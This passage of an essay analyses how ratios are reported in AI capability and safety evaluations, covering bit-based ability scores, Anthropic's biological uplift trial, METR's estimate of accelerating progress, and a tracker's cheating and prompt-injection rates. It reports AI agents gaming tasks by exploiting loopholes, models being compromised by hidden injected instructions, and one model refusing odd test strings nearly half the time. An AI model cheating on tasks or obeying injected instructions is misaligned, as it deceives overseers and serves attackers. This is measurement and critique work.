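| GPT-5.6 Sol | 160 bits | 239 bits | 152 bits |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 102 bits | 148 bits | 94 bits |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77 bits | 125 bits | 98 bits |
| GPT-5.6 Sol compared with 3.5 Flash-Lite | 1.6 times | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
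| GPT-5.6 Sol compared with 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.1 times | 1.9 times | 1.5 times |

If these three machines are equally admissible, the claim that GPT-5.6 Sol has about 1.6 times the ability of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in bits is true on all of them, but the claim that it has at least twice the ability of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is true only on the first. Phi-4-reasoning reverses the order of the two Gemini models. Some of this variation is probably sampling error, since the other two machines certified only 32 and 38 items. A larger set of items would show how much of it comes from the machines.

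Adding more items wouldn't settle where the scale's zero is. The running time enters as a logarithm, so changing the unit of time adds a constant to every difficulty. C-test ONE measures time in tokens. A model with 14 billion parameters performs roughly 28 billion (about 2^35) arithmetic operations per token, so counting operations instead would add about 35 bits to every item's difficulty and every model's ability. GPT-5.6 Sol would then have 195 bits and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 112, and the ratio between them would fall from 2.1 to 1.7.

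We could drop the running time, since it hardly improves the predictions. Zero bits would then describe an item that the reference machine continues without help, as Qwen3-14B did with 15 of the 51 items. That zero is meaningful, but it depends on what Qwen3-14B can already do. A better reference machine would continue more items without help, so some of what now counts as ability would fall to zero.

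The mathematics doesn't supply a common zero either, because switching from one universal computer to another can change the length of the shortest program by up to a constant, roughly the length of a program that lets one imitate the other. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) adds that for Levin complexity this bound holds only if the computers can simulate each other in linear time.

### Bits or steps

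Even with an agreed zero, we would have to choose between two ratios. A difficulty of 20 bits corresponds to about a million steps of search, and 40 bits to about a trillion, so doubling the bits squares the number of steps. A model with an ability of 40 bits is twice as able as a model with 20 if we compare bits, and about a million times as able if we compare steps. A model would need only 21 bits to be twice as able in steps as the model with 20. Thomson's two temperature scales were related in the same way.

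The choice between bits and steps affects whether different reference machines give the same ratios. If one machine's bits are a fixed multiple of another's, the two give the same ratios of bits but different ratios of steps. If their bits differ by a constant, they give the same ratios of steps but different ratios of bits, because adding 10 bits to every item multiplies every number of steps by 1,024. The measured abilities look more like the first case. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in steps is a factor of about 10²⁵ under Qwen3-14B, 10³⁴ under Qwen3-8B and 10¹⁶ under Phi-4-reasoning, but in bits it stays between 1.5 and 2.1. This is a reason to prefer bits for comparing models across these machines. It doesn't make bits the measure of capability, because squaring every ability would change the ratios but still keep them consistent across machines.

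Claude Shannon faced a similar choice when he founded information theory in 1948. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* notes that any increasing function of the number of possible messages could measure information. Shannon chose the logarithm partly because two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one. Two cards have the square of one card's number of possible states, and the logarithm turns that squaring into a doubling. Bits are therefore the natural quantity for comparing storage, because cards can be concatenated by putting them side by side.

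Hernández-Orallo calls his scale "fully additive", but whether bits add depends on how the problems combine. If two locks have a million combinations each, each lock is worth about 20 bits. When each lock clicks at its own right combination, opening both takes at most two million tries, or 21 bits. When nothing happens until both are right at once, it can take a trillion tries, or 40 bits, and only in this case do the bits add. Many sequences resemble the first case, because someone given a sequence that rotates among star ratings, tastes and days of the week can work out each list separately.

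Levin complexity isn't fully additive in theory either. *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (2026) cites a 2004 proof by Ronneburger that the complexity of a pair need not equal the complexity of its first member plus that of the second given the first. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) combines tasks by tossing a biased coin to decide which one comes up in each trial. If the best method for one task also solves the other, the combination is no harder than the first task alone.

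These are ways of combining problems, but a ratio scale of ability would need a way of combining solvers. Two copies of a model with 80 bits aren't equivalent to one model with 160. Splitting a blind search between them would halve the time, which equals a gain of only one bit. For blind searchers, steps would be a better measure than bits, since twice as many searchers get through twice as many steps in the same time. The models that took the test weren't searching blindly, though, and nobody could run 2¹⁶⁰ steps, so the steps describe an imaginary search on the reference machine rather than any model's work.

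A law connecting bits to a resource could also give a reason to prefer one ratio. Hernández-Orallo suggests testing whether ability rises in line with the logarithm of the computing power used to train and run a model. If it did, each extra bit of ability would require multiplying computing power by the same factor. This would be good evidence that equal gaps in bits are equal in some useful sense. However, the logarithm of computing power, like the logarithm of task length, has no natural zero.

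### Whether finding patterns is being capable

C-test ONE uses only sequences, with text in English and mostly Western themes. Its designers count knowledge of these themes as part of ability. *SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, presents a rival test that is built on the same mathematics but aims to be independent of human questions and answers. According to Hernández-Orallo, this test uses mostly binary sequences and treats shared cultural knowledge as contamination. So the theory of complexity doesn't determine whether knowing the months of the year should count, and a model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

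The scores also reflect behaviour that few people would call a lack of ability. GPT-5 nano hit its 8,000-token limit on 73 of 213 attempts, and each counted as a failure. Claude Fable 5.1 refused nearly half the time when it ran alone, perhaps because the odd strings looked like attempts to get round its safety rules. In the main results, another model answered the requests that Fable refused, and supplied about two fifths of the replies credited to Fable.

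The correlation with the Epoch index is some evidence that finding patterns goes along with broader abilities. But tests of intelligence can also conflict with what models achieve elsewhere. *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (Nautilus, 2026) opens with an amateur using ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old mathematical problem, and reports on a test that suggests some newer models are less smart than older ones. Even if the ranking were perfect, a ratio measured on sequences wouldn't carry over to capability in general, since programming or writing might improve by a much larger or smaller factor. "GPT-5.6 Sol has 2.1 times the ability of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite" is true if ability means the difficulty, in bits, at which each model solves half of these sequences, with Qwen3-14B used to calculate the bits and tokens counted as steps, but it is indeterminate without those conditions.

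## Ratios in safety evaluation reports

In safety reports, a ratio can affect which precautions a company takes. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. One test measured "uplift", how much a model helps people with a harmful task, in this case planning to acquire a biological weapon. People with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people without it. According to Anthropic's threat analysis, an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk, while 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable.

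### Uplift of 2.53 times

Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan. The control group could use only basic internet resources, which Anthropic chose as the most easily accessible alternative to AI. The other groups also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a rubric of key steps.

This table compares the average scores with the control group's 25 percent in several ways. The shortfall is the share of marks a group missed, and the odds are calculated as if a score were the chance of earning a mark.

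| Compared with the control group | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | A perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 42% | 63% | 100% |
| Ratio of scores | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Difference in percentage points | 17 | 38 | 75 |
| Ratio of odds | 2.2 | 5.1 | no limit |
| Control group's shortfall divided by this group's | 1.3 | 2.0 | no limit |

Anthropic's 2.53 is the ratio of average scores, so its thresholds presumably refer to that ratio too. Opus 4 would be above the upper threshold if they were applied to the ratio of odds, and well below the lower one if they were applied to the ratio of shortfalls.

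Staying below the upper threshold of 5 times the control group's score was no evidence of safety in this trial, because even a perfect score was only 4 times the control group's. Anthropic also gave an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a difference between scores, it was also out of reach, since the largest possible difference was 0.75. On that reading, a perfect score exactly meets both thresholds when the control group averages 20 percent, because it is then 5 times as high and 80 points higher. If the control group does any better, no model can reach either threshold, however dangerous it is.

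The lower threshold of 2.8 times was attainable, and the result was close to it. If the control group had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, Opus 4's uplift would have been 2.86 times. Chance could easily produce a change of that size in such small groups. Anthropic reports both averages with a range of plus or minus 13 points. If that range is the spread among participants, the ratio has a 95 percent interval of roughly 1.7 to 3.6. Anthropic decided that the result was too close to the threshold to rule out the need for its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, so it didn't treat 2.8 as a strict cutoff between safe and unsafe.

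The ratio also depends on the rubric's easiest steps. If the rubric had included ten more marks for every hundred, and everyone had earned them, the ratio would have been 2.1 for the same plans. Ratios from different rubrics therefore aren't comparable. Anthropic avoided this problem by restating the uplift of an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, as 1.53 times under Deloitte's updated rubric.

Safety depends on the chance that somebody succeeds, and Anthropic says it isn't sure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world. Suppose a task has five independent steps, and the chance of getting each one right rises from 25 to 63 percent. The chance of getting all five right then rises from 0.1 to 10 percent, which is about 100 times higher. But every participant in the trial had at least one critical failure. If one such failure ruins a plan, the success rate was zero in every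 group, and the ratio of success rates is undefined. A rubric ratio of 2.5 is compatible with both cases. Anthropic considered its threshold conservative because writing a plan is much easier than carrying one out. That is reasonable if the trial exaggerates what people could achieve, but not if small improvements at each step multiply.

*Section 2*, an online summary of the safety tests in the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a virology uplift trial in which the control group scored 0.27 on average and participants using the model as an agent scored 0.68. The ratio is 2.52, nearly the same as the figure for Opus 4 a year earlier. The tasks and the marking may have differed, so the similar ratios don't show that the two models help equally.

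The summary also gives critical failures, which averaged 4.3 for participants with Mythos Preview and 6.6 for those with the earlier Opus 4.6. These counts are easier to relate to risk than rubric marks because they measure how far the plans were from working. Their ratio is less useful because, if any critical failure ruins a plan, going from one failure to none matters more than going from 6.6 to 4.3.

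### Five times as much cheating

Rates of bad behaviour are based on counts of events, so they have a true zero and need no rubric for partial marks. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI risks. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat, meaning they exploit a loophole to score well without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time across 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1 percent.

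Fable therefore cheated about five times as often as Astra, or between 4.8 and 5.5 times as often if we allow for rounding. Its odds of cheating were 5.3 times Astra's, a similar ratio because odds and probabilities are nearly equal for rare events. But we could also count the runs without cheating, which were 99.2 percent for Astra and 95.9 percent for Fable. By that count, Astra avoided cheating only 1.03 times as often as Fable.

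"Fable cheated five times as often as Astra in these scenarios" is true of the recorded runs, but the rates don't settle whether "Fable is five times as dishonest", which is a claim about the models' dispositions. Suppose a stronger temptation multiplies both models' odds of cheating by the same factor. When the temptation is strong enough that Astra cheats in half of its runs, Fable cheats in 84 percent, only 1.7 times as often. If dishonesty is a stable trait, the stronger temptation hasn't changed how dishonest either model is, so the ratio of their cheating rates can't be the ratio of their dishonesty.

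The cheating rate also depends on the mix of scenarios. A model that always cheats in one of 25 equally common scenarios and never in the others has a rate of 4 percent, as does a model that cheats in 4 percent of runs in every scenario. The first has a specific fault that its developer might fix, while the second is slightly unreliable everywhere. If one scenario accounted for nearly all of Fable's cheating, dropping that scenario would reduce Fable's rate to about 0.1 percent, which could be lower than Astra's.

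A rate can also depend on how many chances a model gets to fail. Gray Swan's tracker includes prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material an AI system reads. Within 15 attacks, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 percent of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 percent. If every attack on a given model were independent and equally likely to succeed, we could calculate the rates for other numbers of attacks.

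| Number of attacks | Gemini 4 Argon | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (calculated) | 0.16% | 17% | 112 |
| 15 (reported) | 2.3% | 94.3% | 41 |
| 1,000 (calculated) | 79% | nearly 100% | 1.3 |

Real attacks aren't independent, because several may exploit the same weakness and attackers learn from failure, so the calculated rows are not forecasts. They show that "41 times as vulnerable" would be a poor summary even if both reported rates were exact, because the ratio for one attempt would be very different from the ratio for a thousand.

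In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain when it makes sense to compare attack success rates. They distinguish an observed rate from the underlying probability that it estimates. Their first condition, conceptual coherence, is that comparing the underlying probabilities should make sense. Comparing one system's rate for a single attack with another's rate for 15 would fail this condition, even with larger samples. They liken such mistakes to comparing a new treatment's two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate.

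Their second condition is measurement validity: the observed rates must measure those probabilities. Errors in judging what counts as a success can violate this condition, and they distort ratios most when rates are low. If the judge in the cheating test wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of honest runs and caught all the real cheating, the true rates would be about 0.3 percent for Astra and 3.6 percent for Fable, a ratio of 12 instead of 5.

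Precision can't make up for a bad definition. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine defining bad behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". Researchers could measure the rate of such responses very accurately without learning anything about safety. Similarly, better sampling and judging would make "five times as often" more trustworthy, but they wouldn't justify saying "five times as dishonest".

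Like a ranking by overall ability, a ranking by safety can depend on how the tracker's 17 tests are weighted. Gemini 4 Argon resisted prompt injection best, but OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places in the cheating test. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* also notes how much results vary with the type of test.

### Twice the rate of progress

Safety reports also compare how fast models are improving. METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks in 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that a ratio of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising.

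The main public measurement behind "twice" uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Like Epoch AI's estimate of the acceleration in 2024, this ratio compares gains, so it assumes that equal steps on the index represent equal increases in capability.

A mild change of scale can move an estimate of how much faster models are improving from one side of 2 to the other. Suppose a company's best model scores 120 in 2023, 140 in 2025 and 160 in 2026. The score rose by 10 points a year at first and by 20 in the last year, so improvement became twice as fast. If we square all the scores, the last year's gain is 2.3 times the earlier yearly average, and if we take their square roots, it is 1.9 times. All three sets of scores put the models in the same order.

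The choice of models and periods also affects the multiple. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses, and was 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) mentions an earlier figure of 1.7 from one of Anthropic's system cards. METR's estimate was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the multiple.

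Other measures of the same speed-up are much larger. Anthropic's staff merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) points out that this doesn't mean 8 times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, his economic models imply that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's effective output, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

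Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size and framing of an earlier Anthropic survey, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Even accurate answers could differ from 1.9, because code, a person's output and a model's improvement are different quantities.

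### Anthropic's threshold for doubled progress

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, makes one of these multiples a trigger for stronger precautions. One way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in its models' overall capabilities, if automated research is plausibly responsible for much of the increase. The policy defines doubling as making as much progress in one year as in two years at the baseline rate, and distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity.

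Its example is a baseline year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms both triple, so effective computing power grows 9 times. At double the rate of progress, it would grow about 81 times in a year. This is a doubling only on a logarithmic scale. In units of effective computing power, starting from 1, the yearly gain would rise tenfold, from 8 to 80. The example therefore shows which scale to use for effective computing power, but not which to use for capability, where the scale in practice comes from the index.

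The policy compares current progress with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and with the fastest sustained rate it has observed without them. Because the models started from different levels, comparing this year's gain with an earlier one requires each point on the index to represent the same increase in capability.

The comparison with expected progress could require only a scale that ranks the models correctly. Suppose we knew that Anthropic's October 2026 model took one year from a given starting point and would have taken two without AI's help. Progress would then have been twice as fast on any such scale. But nobody can observe what would have happened without AI's help, so researchers have to extrapolate the old trend, and a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another.

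The two baselines can also give different answers. METR guessed that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before and the effects of each cause add up, other factors alone would have raised the rate to 1.2 times its old level. Current progress would then be twice the historical rate but only about 1.7 times the rate expected without AI. These estimates are too rough to show that the threshold remains unmet. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes a comment by Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had crossed it.

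The question of how to report a ratio so close to 2 had already come up in August. Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2, and that METR calculated from its data that one indicator implied 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, but *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

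The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in the data or the effect of a mild change of scale. "Progress doubled in index points per year" is true or false once we specify the models, periods and trend-fitting method, though we may not have enough data to know which. But "Capability improved twice as fast" is indeterminate if other scales are equally admissible.

On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The announcement therefore doesn't show that the August ratio was really above 2.

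### Whether a policy needs ratios of capability

A cut-off on a single test only requires that scores rank models in order. For two long virology tasks, Anthropic took scores below 50 percent to rule out concern and scores above 80 percent to confirm it. Opus 4 scored 83 percent on the first task. If we add 10 points to every score and cut-off, the upper cut-off becomes 90, Opus 4 scores 93, and no model's verdict changes.

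A threshold stated as a multiple of another score is harder to convert to a new scale, because the equivalent multiple depends on that other score. If a control group scores 25 percent, an uplift of 2.8 times means a score of 70 percent. Adding 10 points to both scores gives 35 and 80, a ratio of 2.3. If the control group scores 10 percent, the same threshold means a score of 28 percent, and adding 10 points to both gives a ratio of 1.9.

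Ranking models by capability can also support a judgment about a whole model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 starts its risk assessment from the finding that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. It also reports no new concerning alignment properties. This reasoning doesn't require a ratio between the two models' capabilities. However, a model that is weaker overall could still be stronger at something dangerous, so the ranking has to hold for the abilities that matter to the risk.

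Cut-offs are hard to place because ranking models provides no basis for choosing 80 percent instead of 70. One solution is to compare models with people. In another test, Anthropic set the limit at matching or beating experts on more than 80 percent of 33 questions. Under its 2026 policy, the company considers whether a well-resourced team could use a model in place of one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Being at least as useful as such a specialist is easier to connect with danger than a test score is, and the comparison doesn't require a multiple.

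Much of the 2026 policy relies on arguments of this kind, because Anthropic says it can't yet specify which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this has a disadvantage, because developers may disagree about what counts as a good risk assessment. An outsider can check a numerical cut-off more easily, even if its exact position is partly arbitrary.

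Some safety decisions need ratios of quantities other than capability. To weigh a model's benefits against its dangers, a regulator may need to estimate the probability of a disaster and the damage it would do. If a model raises the yearly probability from 1 in 10,000 to 2.5 in 10,000, the risk is 2.5 times as high. The multiple is the same if the probability rises from 10 to 25 percent, but the added risk is 1,000 times as large, so the starting level matters even when the ratio is well defined. Perrier says that quantitative risk analysis needs variables whose scale types are known. Probabilities, costs and durations meet that requirement, and measuring them doesn't require a unit of capability.

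Anthropic's policy already uses a cost ratio in its other test for the research threshold. A set of models passes if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of 5.

The speed of progress matters mainly because it determines how long people have to prepare. A policy could use the number of months between two fixed milestones, such as a model first matching a junior researcher and first matching a senior one. If that interval shrinks from 24 months to 12, it has halved, whatever scale we use for capability. But there are few such milestones, and they provide evidence only after models reach them. Zinner notes that waiting for results can make a safety decision lag behind the research it is meant to govern. An index gives earlier warning, so its ratio is a useful reason to investigate, and precautions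 should start well before the estimate reaches 2.

### A rule for reporting ratios

Anyone who reports a ratio in a safety evaluation should state the quantity, its unit, its zero point and the test conditions, and say which rescalings or other choices would change the conclusion. The table gives this information for the three reported ratios.

| Ratio | Quantity and unit | Zero | Conditions | What could change the conclusion |
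|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 | average rubric score, in percent | no marks | two days to write a plan; control group with the internet only | using odds or shortfalls; adding easy marks |
| Fable's cheating rate, about 5 times Astra's | share of runs with cheating, in percent | no cheating | 25 scenarios | changing the scenarios; counting honest runs; correcting the judge's errors |
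| Anthropic's progress, about 1.9 times as fast | gain on its index, in points per year | no gain | its own models, including unreleased ones, before and after October 2025 | stretching part of the index; including other developers |

A report doesn't need a table like this for every number. "Participants with Opus 4 averaged 63 percent on the rubric, against 25 percent for those with only the internet" is hardly longer than "2.53× uplift", and it lets readers calculate whichever comparison they need. Authors who can't say what quantity their multiple refers to should report only the ranking, if the evidence supports one.
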